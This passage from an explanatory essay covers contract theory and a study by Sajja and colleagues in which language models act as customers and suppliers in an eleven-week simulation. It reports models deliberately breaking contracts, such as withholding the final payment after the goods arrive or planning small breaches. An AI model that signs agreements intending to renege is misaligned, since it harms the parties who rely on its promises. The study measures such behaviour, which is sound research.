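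An honest plan can be the supplier's best option even if the customer sometimes fails to spot a dishonest one. Suppose the customer spots a plan to deliver nothing with probability p and never mistakes an honest supplier for a dishonest one. Planning to deliver nothing then brings the supplier 8(1 − p) on average, which is less than the 5 from an honest plan if p is above 3/8. If p is below 3/8, a resolute supplier would plan to cheat. The supplier must also be likely to carry out an honest plan. If it does so with probability q, the customer expects 5q − 10(1 − q) and should accept only if q exceeds 2/3. The customer may well have a better estimate of q than the supplier does, particularly if it has seen the supplier's record.

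The last row of the table shows where the theorem fails. A customer who knows that the supplier will deliver slightly less than promised still expects 2, which is better than no deal, so the customer accepts. The supplier then gets 6 by planning to cheat a little and only 5 by planning to comply. Under resolute choice, the supplier should therefore plan the small breach, and it will carry out that plan as faithfully as any other.

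Sajja and colleagues extend the theorem to a customer that may also cheat. The supplier's best plan is then to comply if the customer complies and to stop dealing if it doesn't. This deters an early breach, because the customer would lose the remaining deliveries, but not a breach at the end, when the supplier has nothing left to withhold. The supplier could still refuse the contract if it knew in advance that the customer planned a late breach that would leave the supplier worse off than no deal. Neither threat deters a breach that is both late and small. Sajja and colleagues conclude that full compliance may require repeated dealings, reputation or penalties.

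### Eleven weeks of payments and deliveries

Sajja and colleagues built a simulation in which a customer pays a supplier in six separate weeks and the supplier delivers in the five weeks between them. They tested three language models in both roles on 180 ready-made contracts. The models' partners were simple programs, and the most informative one kept the contract until the model broke it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, was the first to break the contract in 90% of its games against this partner, usually by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. Its turn-by-turn compliance rate looked much better at 83%, which is the rate for a customer who makes five payments out of six. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A program that always tried to comply failed in 3% of games because of bad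 luck with prices and deliveries.

Difficulty doesn't explain these breaches, since the models were no more compliant with contracts that were easier to satisfy. In an analysis they call preliminary, Sajja and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' reasoning. It classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers', so error accounts for a good part of the suppliers' breaches.

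The deliberate breaches are not cases of temptation, because the prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff and that goal stayed the same for all eleven weeks. It is also unclear how many of the models abandoned a plan, since a customer that signed the contract intending to skip the last payment broke its promise but kept its plan. So the breach rates measure how far others can rely on these agents' promises, and they may be a poor measure of how well the agents keep their own plans.

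The breach rate fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the prompt told the models not to breach first or that they would deal with the same partner again. Suppliers that received both messages gave up the gains from cheating, but they earned substantially less than the program that always tried to comply. The designer had supplied the resolve to comply, but the models still lacked some of the ability to plan around uncertain prices and deliveries.

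The simulation also tested whether agents give up a plan when they should. If a customer never pays, a supplier should stop at once. GPT-5.6 Sol did so and lost nothing, while Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 11.4 on average and Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 before it stopped. In another game, Claude Opus 5 delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then decided that breaking the contract was cheaper.

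Parties to a contract can settle such cases in advance, for example with a clause that lets the supplier make up a missed delivery the following week or lets the customer deduct its value from the next payment. Such clauses do for two parties what the filter override does for a single agent. The models seldom included them unless the prompt suggested it. When it did, they added more clauses, but their contracts were hardly more likely to succeed.
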